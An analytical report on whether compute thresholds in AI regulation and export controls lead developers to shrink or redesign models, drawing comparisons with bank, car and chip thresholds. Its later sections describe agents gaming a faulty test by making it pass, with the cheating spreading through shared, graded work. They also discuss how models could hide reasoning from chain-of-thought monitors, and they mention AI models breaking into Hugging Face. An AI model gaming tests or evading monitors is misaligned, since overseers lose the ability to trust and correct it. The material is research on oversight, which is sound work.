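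According to Export Compliance Daily, officials said that the density limit would catch the A800 and H800. The A800 had the same processing power as the A100, so dropping the interconnect test would probably have been enough to catch it. The density limit is more useful against what manufacturers could try next, which is making several small chips, each below the limit on total power, and selling them to be used together. The density limit could still catch these chips, because shrinking a chip reduces its total power but not its density. An AI company might similarly divide work among several small models.

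Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about a seventh of the H100's processing power but slightly faster memory, so it was better suited to running finished models than to training new ones. Nvidia had to reduce the H20's capabilities far more than the A800's, because the new rule was based on something closer to what makes a chip useful for training. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, and in July it said it would grant licences.

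### Banking

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, tightened regulation for American banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and again for those with more than $50 billion. Above $10 billion, a bank came under the supervision of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, had to run yearly stress tests, and could charge shops only about half as much as before when customers paid by debit card. Above $50 billion, it also needed more capital, more assets it could sell quickly, and a plan for winding itself down in an orderly way if it failed.

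Two studies by Federal Reserve researchers looked for bunching. *Fear of $10 Billion* (Morgan and Yang, 2016), published on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, examined the quarterly assets of banks between $9 billion and $11 billion for about five years before and after the act. *Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision* (Hou and Warusawitharana, 2018) compared the number of banks up to 20% below each threshold with the number up to 20% above it.

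| Measure | Before the act | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of observations from $9 billion to $11 billion that were under $10 billion | 48% | 77% |
| Share of observations from $9 billion to $10 billion followed by a year above the line | 15% | 7% |
| Banks just below $10 billion for each one just above | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Banks just below $50 billion for each one just above | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Banks just below $25 billion for each one just above (no legal line) | 1.4 | 1.4 |

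The change at $10 billion is hard to dismiss because nothing similar happened at $25 billion, and Morgan and Yang found no shift between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion. The result at $50 billion is much less certain, since the later ratio compares an average of 3.4 banks with 1.8. Morgan and Yang found too few banks near that threshold to draw systematic conclusions.

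Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds also increased their assets and loans more slowly. But Hou and Warusawitharana cite work on the debit-card rule by Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech, who found that banks passed the cost on through higher account fees and didn't strategically avoid the $10 billion threshold.

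The banks that did hold back usually did so for only a few years. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* (2021), found that banks took in deposits more slowly as they approached $10 billion and then bought another bank to jump well past it. Of the 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion at some point before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. Banks that delayed earned lower returns while they waited, and then bought larger and riskier banks than usual.

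Marsh and Jacobs (2026), in *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis?*, counted 61 banks that had under $10 billion in assets in mid-2010 and more than that by the end of 2024. Much of their growth came from mergers. Other banks stayed below the $10 billion threshold and grew more slowly. The threshold was irrelevant to most banks, since 95% had no more than $6 billion in assets.

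How costly was it to cross? Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, worked this out from the bunching itself. They looked for the marginal bank, the one that would do equally well by staying just below the line or by growing to its preferred size and paying the cost of regulation. If s is that preferred size divided by the threshold, and τ is the cost of regulation as a share of profit, then

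τ = 1 − (1 + ln s) / s

At the $10 billion threshold, the marginal bank would have grown to about $11 billion, so s is about 1.1 and τ is about 0.4% (the paper's exact estimate is 0.41%). At $50 billion, the marginal bank would have had about $52 billion, which gives an additional cost of 0.11%. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the two costs total about $4.2 million a year, enough to pay 52 compliance officers.

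Banks had reported much higher costs in surveys, 9.9% of profit in one and 1.8% in another. Alvero and colleagues think the industry may have exaggerated to win relief from the rules. Comparing the expenses of banks above and below the threshold understated the cost, showing almost none, partly because banks could choose which side to be on.

The formula also shows why avoidance is concentrated near the threshold. A bank near its most profitable size loses very little by being slightly smaller, because the last few loans add little profit. As the bank moves further below that size, the loss grows more than proportionally. To keep a bank that would otherwise reach $12 billion below the threshold, regulation would have to cost about 1.5% of profit, more than three times the estimated cost. For a bank that would otherwise reach $20 billion, it would have to cost about 15%.

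Congress loosened the rules in 2018. Alvero and colleagues found that the estimated cost at $10 billion then fell by about half and the extra cost at $50 billion almost disappeared. In 2019, regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold with new ones at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) found less bunching at $50 billion afterward and about twice as many banks growing past it. New clusters formed below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion. Five banks still crossed the $100 billion threshold and four crossed the $250 billion one, so the new thresholds didn't stop growth, but these numbers are too small to show whether the thresholds slowed it.

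Regulators had already applied the thresholds to a banking group's combined assets, so a group can't avoid them by splitting into several subsidiaries of $9 billion each. Otherwise, regulators were slow to adjust, and when they did, they mostly relaxed the rules. The 2019 thresholds are still fixed dollar amounts that don't rise with inflation. In June 2026, banking associations asked the Federal Reserve to raise them and then adjust them automatically, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026).

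### Employment law

Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. Among other things, such a firm had to set up a works council, share profits with its staff and follow a stricter procedure for large layoffs. A firm with 49 employees that hired one more person took on all these obligations at once.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. They used a standard economic model in which better managers run larger firms. The model predicts a smooth range of firm sizes without the labour laws. When the laws are included, some managers who could run a somewhat larger firm stay just below 50 employees, while the best ones pay the cost and grow. Fitting the model to actual firm sizes, they estimated that this cost was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

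The damage to the wider economy depended heavily on whether wages could fall. In an earlier version, based on data from 2002 to 2007, Garicano and colleagues estimated the loss at below 1% of France's GDP if wages could fall freely and above 5% if they couldn't. Lower wages put much of the cost on workers but let them keep their jobs, while firms that can't cut wages hire fewer people. Workers lost the most in either case, and small firms gained because they could hire more cheaply without having to follow the rules.

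These losses are model estimates, so unlike a simple count of firms, they depend on the model's assumptions. According to the study, the firms that stay small include some whose managers could have used more workers productively. The people those firms would have hired work somewhere less productive or not at all.

### Four conditions for avoidance

The cases differ in how much a company gained by avoiding the threshold and how much it gave up to do so. Four conditions explain most of the difference.

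| Case | Cost of being on the wrong side | Cost of changing the measured attribute | Loss of product value | Regulator's reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese cars | A stricter fuel target | Low: carmakers could control weight to within 10 kilograms | Small for the buyer | New steps in 2009, still based on weight |
| US light trucks | A stricter fuel standard | Low for borderline models, high for an ordinary car | Often none, since many buyers wanted trucks | Decades; the separate truck standard remained |
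| AI chips | No sales to China without a licence | Low for the interconnect | Modest for the A800, large for the H20 | About a year |
| US banks | 0.41% of profit at $10 billion | Slower growth | Small near the line, then rising quickly | Eight years, and then looser rules |
| French firms | Equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour | Fewer employees | Lost output | The line stayed at 50 throughout the study |

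Firms can have reason to avoid a threshold even when crossing it would cost little. Many banks stayed below theirs to avoid a cost of less than half a percent of profit, because a bank close to the line gave up little by waiting to cross it. Nvidia had much more at stake and responded to the export rules within weeks. Regulators' response matters most for how long avoidance remains worthwhile. Japanese carmakers could rely on weight-based targets for decades, whereas Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips were legal to sell in China without a licence for about a year or less.

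Some of these conditions hold for training compute. Compute is easier to change than any attribute in the table. Using less of it saves money, as Ball pointed out, whereas a Japanese carmaker had to add material and a bank had to turn away deposits.

The loss of product value is small near the threshold, too. On Ho and colleagues' scale, trimming a run by a fifth sets a developer back less than a month of progress. By the reasoning behind Alvero and colleagues' formula, a developer that has chosen the most profitable size for a run loses little by giving up the last few percent of compute, because they bring in about as much as they cost. But the condition fails for large cuts. Going from 10^26 operations to just under 10^25 would set a developer back more than eight months, and few companies competing for the best model would accept that.

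Some regulators can respond faster than others. BIS could rewrite its chip rule without a vote in Congress, and the European Commission can amend its threshold or designate a single model below it. California officials can only recommend changes to the legislature. Even a response as fast as BIS's would take about a year, and leading AI companies release several models in that time.

The cost of crossing the compute threshold is disputed and probably depends on the developer's size. The banking surveys are a reason to be careful with companies' self-reported figures.

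### Where the comparison breaks down

AI companies grow past a threshold much faster than banks do. The typical small bank in Marsh and Jacobs' data grew by 4.9% a year, so it would take more than four and a half years to go from $8 billion to $10 billion. The compute used for the largest AI training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a company goes from 8 × 10^25 operations to 10^26 in about seven weeks. A bank that stops growing for a year ends up about 5% smaller than it would have been, while a frontier developer that holds its compute flat for a year ends up with a fifth of what it would have used. If most banks held back only temporarily, a leading AI company has much more reason to keep any pause short.

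This argument applies less to a company that isn't trying to build the largest model. A firm that sells cheap, specialised models may be content to stay at 9 × 10^25 operations for years, particularly as better methods make each operation more productive.

Crossing the threshold also has more lasting consequences in California than in banking. A bank that shrinks can eventually leave the stricter category, but California defines a frontier developer partly by what it has already trained, so a company that has passed 10^26 once remains one even if its next model is smaller. It can still avoid the duties that come with each new frontier model, such as the transparency report, but the incentive to stay below the line is strongest for companies that have never crossed it.

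There are also too few AI models to use the standard method. Ito and Sallee had data on more than a thousand car models a year, and Garicano and colleagues had data on every firm in France. Kumar and Manning estimated that only two publicly available AI models had used more than 10^26 operations by April 2025. Even with more models, it would be hard to estimate the smooth distribution that the method needs, because developers keep changing both the size of their training runs and their techniques.

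Training compute is also measured less reliably than bank assets or car weights. Banks report their assets every quarter, and the Japanese government records the weight of every car model. AI developers often keep training compute secret, and the European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. An error that large could make a model just above the threshold appear well below it, hiding a real cluster of models near the threshold. It could also let a developer report a convenient figure without changing the model.

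The most serious problem for the question of architecture is that bunching reveals only small adjustments, such as a developer trimming a run to finish just under 10^26 operations. It would miss a company that replaced one large model with ten small ones, because all ten would be far below the threshold. It would also miss a company that built a powerful but narrow system, which might be far above the threshold and still outside the rule.

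For changes like these, light trucks and chips are better comparisons than banks. A narrow AI system resembles a vehicle in a laxer category. A rise in the number of such systems would be as hard to interpret as the growing share of trucks, because narrow systems could become popular for many reasons. Evidence about a particular product would be more convincing. The A800 is a clear case because Nvidia already sold an almost identical chip, and the only important difference was the feature that the rule measured. The AI equivalent would be a developer that sells a large model where no threshold applies and a group of smaller models where a threshold applies, with no difference in price or performance to explain the choice.

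## Do the rules cost enough to change what developers build

American banks stayed below $10 billion in assets to avoid a cost of less than half a percent of profit, so a compute rule doesn't have to be expensive to change what some developers do. What matters is how the cost compares with what a developer gives up by staying outside the rule. Avoidance pays only if

S > L + R

Here S is the compliance cost saved, L is the profit lost by selling a less capable model (minus the savings on compute), and R is the cost of redesigning the model or the product around it.

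In Europe, S is worth less than it looks because the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold.

### Estimates of compliance costs

The most relevant European estimate comes from the *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules. It puts the combined cost of extra staff for internal testing, an outside evaluation, and paperwork at about €980,000 for a model at 10^25 operations and €1.4 million for one at 10^26. These figures are probably high for the items they cover, because they assume San Francisco salaries and a draft of the AI Act that was tougher on general-purpose models than the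 final one. They leave out the cost of reporting incidents but include documentation, part of which a provider must produce even below the threshold.

The Future Society describes these costs as negligible, at 0.42% and 0.07% of the total investment in a model. But its totals include buying the chips, which a developer can use again. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of a training run of 10^25 operations at tens of millions of euros. If that means €20 million to €90 million, compliance adds between 1% and 5% to the cost of the training run alone.

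Two other figures often appear in this debate. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act costs up to €400,000 or adds up to 17% to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% to a 2021 study of AI systems and applies the €400,000 only to "some types" of system. Neither figure was made for large general-purpose models, and the 17% can't sensibly be scaled up to them. Applied to The Future Society's model at 10^25 operations, it would give a compliance cost of about €40 million, some forty times The Future Society's own estimate.

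Most available estimates for the American rules are in hours of work. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected a reporting rule under President Biden's executive order to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculates that this is 333 hours per company and notes that industry groups thought the total far too low. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, then had three chatbots play the part of a compliance officer. Their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours.

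*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) used a similar method on a draft of New York's RAISE Act and estimated that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Asking chatbots is a weak method, and the hours probably overstate what California requires because the draft included yearly outside audits. At the hourly rates in Rinehart's earlier article, from $101 for an in-house lawyer to $395 for a contract engineer, the first year would cost about $110,000 to $1.1 million.

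These costs also overlap. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier draft of California's law, points out that the EU's code of practice requires safety frameworks to cover more than California's do. A company that cuts a model's training compute to 9 × 10^25 operations escapes the American rules but is still at nine times the European threshold, so if it sells in Europe, it has to do most of the compliance work anyway.

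### A worked example

L is harder to estimate than S, but a simple model gives an idea of its size. Suppose that each doubling of training compute adds the same amount of revenue, much as each doubling adds the same amount of capability on Ho and colleagues' scale. Suppose too that the company has planned the most profitable size of run, at which the last operation brings in exactly what it costs. If K is the compute cost of that run and s is its size divided by the threshold, then cutting the run back to the threshold costs

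L = K × (ln s − 1 + 1/s)

The company loses K × ln s in revenue and gets back K × (1 − 1/s) in compute.

At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a run of 1.1 × 10^26 costs $77 million. Cutting it to the American threshold costs 77 × (0.0953 − 1 + 0.9091), or about $340,000. Leaving out some training text takes almost no redesign, so R is close to zero. The cut therefore saves money if compliance costs $1.1 million, but not if it costs $110,000. For a planned run of 1.5 × 10^26, the loss is $7.6 million, well above either compliance estimate. Going from 10^26 to 10^25 would cost $98 million.

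The same formula gives the largest planned run worth trimming. Heim and Koessler's price is low, so the table also uses a higher one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists GPT-4's training run at $41 million, which implies about $200 million for 10^26 operations.

| Threshold | Cost of a run at the threshold | Compliance cost saved | Largest run worth trimming |
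| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European, 10^25 | €20 million to €90 million | €0.98 million | 1.15 to 1.33 × 10^25 |
| American, 10^26 | $70 million to $200 million | $0.11 million to $1.1 million | 1.03 to 1.18 × 10^26 |

So avoidance makes sense only for runs that would have ended slightly over the threshold. This result doesn't depend much on the estimates of compliance costs. If the true American cost were $11 million, ten times the highest estimate, trimming a run larger than about 1.6 × 10^26 operations would still not pay.

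The revenue assumption is more doubtful. If most customers choose whichever model is best, a small loss of capability could cost a leading company far more than the formula predicts. A company short of chips or time also stops below the most profitable size, so each operation it gives up loses it more revenue than the compute would have cost.

When a developer changes the architecture instead of leaving out some text, R is no longer close to zero. The Future Society estimates that the staff behind a model like GPT-4 cost about €41 million a year. A redesign that occupied them for one month would cost €3.4 million, more than twice the total cost of European compliance at 10^26 operations. A company seems unlikely to replace a large model with a group of small ones, or with an unfamiliar kind of network, just to avoid that compliance cost.

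### Delay, liability and disclosure

Delay could change this result. On Ho and colleagues' scale, releasing a model a week late loses about as much ground as cutting the run's compute by 6%. The Future Society assumes four months of additional testing for a model at 10^25 operations but counts only the salaries. If the tests delayed release by the full four months, the company would lose as much as if it had cut its compute by two-thirds. It would then do better to shrink a run of almost three times the threshold to just below it than to accept the delay.

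That is an extreme case, because developers can test a model while still training it, and neither the EU nor California makes them wait for official approval. Security work may cause longer delays. OpenAI said its stronger safeguards for training and testing had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. But OpenAI adopted those safeguards for its own reasons, so staying under a threshold wouldn't have saved it the money.

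The fines in SB 53, which California passed, give developers much less reason to avoid the law than those in the vetoed SB 1047 would have. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation, while SB 1047 allowed up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. On a $70 million run, that would have meant up to $7 million for a first violation and $21 million for later ones.

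Companies also dislike not knowing what a rule will require. The software industry group BSA (2025) complained that the compute threshold in the EU's draft guidelines created legal uncertainty. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules for frontier developers (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so nobody can yet estimate the full cost of complying with that law. The cost of disclosure is even harder to estimate. California lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, which limits the damage, but competitors can still learn something from a redacted report.

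### Looking for a cluster below the line

If many developers were shrinking training runs to avoid the rules, there should be unusually many models just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, which keeps the best public list, had found 33 models by about mid-2025 that probably used at least 10^25. Six of those had estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, just above the European threshold, including two models from Inflection and one each from Mistral and Huawei. Below the threshold, Epoch AI mentions Meta's Movie Gen, a video generator, and Yi Lightning, a Chinese language model. But Meta also trained Llama 3.1 405B with nearly four times the threshold, so Movie Gen doesn't look like an attempt to avoid European duties.

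There is no sign of models clustering just below 10^26 either. The highest estimate under that threshold is 6.4 × 10^25, for GPT-4.5, and the next one up is 1.5 × 10^26, for Claude Opus 4.

This list would probably look much the same if some developers were avoiding the rules. When a company publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its test scores. It checked this method on models with known totals and was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25. For one of Meta's Llama 3 models, the true figure was 6.3 × 10^24 and the estimate 2.0 × 10^25. Both estimates wrongly put the models above the European threshold. The error is largest for the developers that matter most here, those that stay below the threshold by using better methods, because their higher scores make it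 look as if they used more compute.

Even the better-documented entries are imprecise. In Epoch AI's wider database, the label "Confident" means the estimate is accurate to within a factor of three. A group of models at 9 × 10^24 could therefore be listed anywhere from 3 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^25. Another 22 models might be above or below 10^25.

Even with better estimates, there would be too few models to reliably tell avoidance from chance. If 20 models were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, one or two should fall within 10% below the US threshold of 10^26 by chance. Four or more would look suspicious, but that would happen about 6% of the time even if no developer were avoiding the threshold.

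Epoch AI's list also ends too early to show how developers behaved under any of these rules. It stops at about the time the European duties began in August 2025, and before SB 53 became law. It could still show developers preparing for the European rules.

### What developers have said about the thresholds

No developer appears to have said publicly that a compute threshold shaped a model's design, a release or a choice of market. When Yew and colleagues catalogued ways around the AI Act in June 2025, they found "little documentation" of companies using them, and relied on precedents from other fields. One precedent resembles switching architectures to avoid a rule. After the EU regulated genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified.

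*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission on the EU's draft guidelines, comes closest to admitting that the rules could change what developers build. It warns that adding later training to a model's original compute total could create "perverse incentives, such as avoiding minor safety modifications" to stay under the threshold. This is a prediction, and the same submission asks the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26. The incentive could also apply to very few models. If later training takes about 1% as much compute as pretraining, as Heim and Koessler found was usual, only a model already within about 1% of the threshold would cross it because of later training.

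European law has influenced design in other ways. The Swiss public institutions behind Apertus, a language model released in September 2025, wanted a fully open model that respects the AI Act. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes this goal in terms of transparency and lawful data, not compute. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, while Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI said they would follow it (*How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*). Refusing to sign doesn't exempt Meta from the Act or mean that it has left the European market.

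### Other reasons for smaller runs

Observers could easily mistake an ordinary decision to use less training compute for an attempt to avoid regulation. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less than GPT-4.5. A critic of thresholds might have concluded that OpenAI cut compute to avoid a legal threshold.

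Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) offers a better explanation. New reinforcement-learning methods had made the later stages of training much more productive. Epoch AI supposes, for illustration, that GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of later training could match that performance with only $20 million of pretraining. That would save $180 million, more than a hundred times any compliance estimate for a single model.

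OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have required more experiments, training data and time. The company was under pressure to release something soon. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming, and Epoch AI analyst Josh You suggests in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's weakness in coding as "a big disaster".

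The legal thresholds explain the drop in compute much less well. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used less than 10^26 operations but more than six times 10^25. Using less compute for its successor would therefore have changed nothing under the American rules, and would have avoided the European threshold only if OpenAI had cut compute by more than five-sixths. Epoch AI also expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, which would be surprising if OpenAI were trying to stay below a threshold.

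Serving costs also favor models with fewer active parameters, since halving that number roughly halves the computation per token. Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered for GPT-5, because OpenAI could have trained a large model first and distilled it into a cheaper one. Final training runs also compete with research for the same chips. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Thresholds largely exclude that compute, so a lab that moves chips from its final run to experiments will report a lower total, whatever its reason for moving them.

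Export controls on chips have limited Chinese laboratories more than the European rule has. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a LessWrong post, puts the pretraining of DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 at about 3 × 10^24 operations each. A company that only wanted to stay under the European threshold of 10^25 could have used three times as much. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on roughly 2,000 H800s, which can each do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of full speed, those chips would need nearly five months to reach 10^25.

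### Companies that ask for more regulation

Some of the largest developers support these duties, which suggests that the duties are not costly enough to design around. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that Anthropic supported the bill, while industry groups opposed it or wanted changes. Anthropic has since backed a lower compute threshold, which it says would cover more of its own models. It would be odd for a company to do this if it had kept most of its 2026 models under 10^26 operations to escape the law.

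OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and then, in August 2026, asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve security throughout development. Two of OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier, so the company had a reputation to repair, and it was already paying for many of these measures. The request would change what covered developers must do but not which models the law covers, so it shows that OpenAI can accept heavier duties but is only indirect evidence about the threshold.

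Critics argue that large companies support such rules because they hurt rivals more. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the executive Darren Kimura, who doubts that OpenAI's competitors could absorb the cost of such safeguards as easily. In *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a campaign document against the RAISE Act, the American Innovators Network similarly argues that paperwork and outside reviews favour incumbents and could drive new companies out of New York.

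The Future Society's figures partly support this argument. Compliance costs 1.34% of the investment in a model trained with 10^24 operations but only 0.07% at 10^26, because much of the work costs the same for any model. But the American laws exempt most small companies altogether. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies fall under SB 53's rules for large developers. A start-up that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has only the lighter duties.

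The critics may be right about the motive. If so, the companies they describe are the least likely to avoid the thresholds, because a company that gains from being regulated has no reason to redesign its models to escape regulation. A challenger with modest revenue, no safety team and a planned training run slightly over a threshold is more likely to do so, and such a company seldom testifies to legislatures or publishes its training compute.

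### Evidence that could separate avoidance from drift

Regulators could use dated training plans to check whether developers shrink training runs to stay under a threshold. If a developer planned a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations but stopped at 9.9 × 10^25, that would suggest it was avoiding a 10^26 threshold, particularly if the model was still improving. Regulators would need final totals accurate to within a few percent. The European Commission allows a 30% error, which is larger than most of the adjustments developers would find worth making.

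Comparing companies would also help, because developers already subject to the heavier duties save less by keeping another model below the threshold than developers that have never crossed it. If only the newcomers stop just short of the threshold, they are likely avoiding the rules, but if established companies do the same, their reasons are more likely to be technical or commercial. The best evidence that the rules changed a company's choice of architecture would be internal cost comparisons showing that it preferred the large model until it included the cost of compliance.

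A change in the law would be the clearest test. If the Commission raised its threshold to 10^26, as the industry submission asked, developers that had kept models just below 10^25 to avoid the rules should train their next ones above 10^25. Developers that had kept their models small because of serving costs or a lack of chips would have no new reason to make them bigger.

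## Are the systems outside the rules harder to oversee

Some capable systems will fall outside the rules, whether or not the rules pushed developers toward them. How much this matters depends on what "less scrutinized" means. It can mean that the developer has fewer legal duties, so nobody has to test the system or report on it. It can also mean that the system is hard to test and understand, so even a developer who wants to check it learns little.

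Systems outside the rules aren't always harder to oversee than those inside them. DeepSeek-V3 has only the lighter European duties, but it is a transformer whose weights anyone can download, so researchers can examine it with all the usual tools. OpenAI is the kind of large developer that the laws target, yet it has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026).

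A shift to other kinds of system would be most worrying if those systems were both less regulated and harder to study. Outsiders may still find faults in a system that is exempt from the rules but easy to study. If a system is hard to study but covered by the law, the regulator at least knows about it and can ask questions.

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the technical side of oversight, monitorability, as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that many monitoring methods are new and that researchers don't yet understand their limits well.

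### Testing one model when many work together

Safety tests often examine one copy of a model working alone. Inside a scaffold, the same model also reads tool results, notes and other agents' work, and any of these can change what it does.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured cheating in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task properly. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by having its program return the wrong answer the test expected.

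In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. Software usually labelled each entry "accepted" if the code passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. These are the results for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, from several of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| The task alone | 7% |
| The task and a sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 44% |
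| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The 44% is striking because those agents had no teammates. A single sentence about how the system accepted work was enough to make them cheat. That sentence is part of the scaffold, not the model, so a developer who tested the model without it would have found little cheating.

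Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters was 11% in the first round after it started and 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating stayed at 12%. In smaller teams, warnings worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. When the warning came after that, 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

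The cheating didn't always continue. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate fell to 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

These results come from a narrow setting. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and about 80% of the agents were the same OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But two small open models with 8 billion parameters each also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, so the problem could well affect a group of small models.

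The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a similar case outside the laboratory, in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread among agents through a message board. The foundation is unsure how strong the effect was. The agents probably wouldn't have found the board if they hadn't already been looking for ways to cheat.

Teams of models that the law covers have the same weakness, so staying under a threshold doesn't cause it. The legal gap makes it more likely that nobody looks for the problem, because a company that only writes a scaffold generally has no duty to test the whole system. Vaid recommends that tests of frontier models let agents see one another's graded work.

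### Reasoning that never becomes text

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers use other models to check this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that the text is informative because of how transformers process tokens. Each token passes through the layers in order, and the model can return a later layer's result to an earlier layer only by writing it as a token and reading it again.

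If each layer counts as one step, a model with 100 layers can do about 100 steps in a row before it has to write something. With 1,000 written tokens, it can do up to 100,000. Hard tasks therefore require written notes, and people can usually read them because the model learned to write from human text. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, found that monitors catch more misbehaviour when they can read the reasoning than when they see only the model's actions.

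Korbak and colleagues don't claim that monitoring a model's written reasoning makes the model safe. The written reasoning may look harmless while the damaging part stays inside the network, and some dangerous actions may need very little reasoning. A model that can detect monitoring might also learn to disguise what it writes.

Some newer designs use **latent reasoning**, which lets a model reason without writing. The model feeds the vector, or list of numbers, from its last layer back in as the next input, without choosing a word. It can reason this way for many steps without leaving any text. Latent reasoning appeals to developers because it takes fewer steps and costs less to run. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that commercial and technical pressures could end developers' ability to monitor written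 reasoning.

That would also weaken some arguments developers hope to use to show that their models are safe. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says that such arguments require the most advanced systems to "keep looking like LLMs" with readable reasoning, unless another model can translate the unreadable reasoning.

Experiments on small models suggest that the loss is real but uneven. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) trained models with about a billion parameters to use hints, such as a user's guess at the answer. They then gave the models the same question with and without a hint, and tested whether a monitor could tell when the hint had changed the answer.

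On mathematics problems, written reasoning helped monitors because the steps often led to a different answer from the one the model gave. With latent reasoning, monitors had no such mismatch to read. But a monitor that looked at the model's internal numbers did well with either kind of reasoning. Translating the latent steps into text also made them as easy to monitor as written reasoning in mathematics, but not on general questions, where many lines of reasoning can support the same answer.

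So overseers lose the most when they can only send the model questions and read its answers, as outside testers often must, while a developer with access to the model's internals loses less.

Looped models, a less extreme design, run each token through the same layers several times before producing the next one. The 2.6-billion-parameter version of ByteDance's Ouro has 48 layers and normally uses four loops, so each token passes through 192 layers of computation (48 × 4). With eight loops, it passes through 384.

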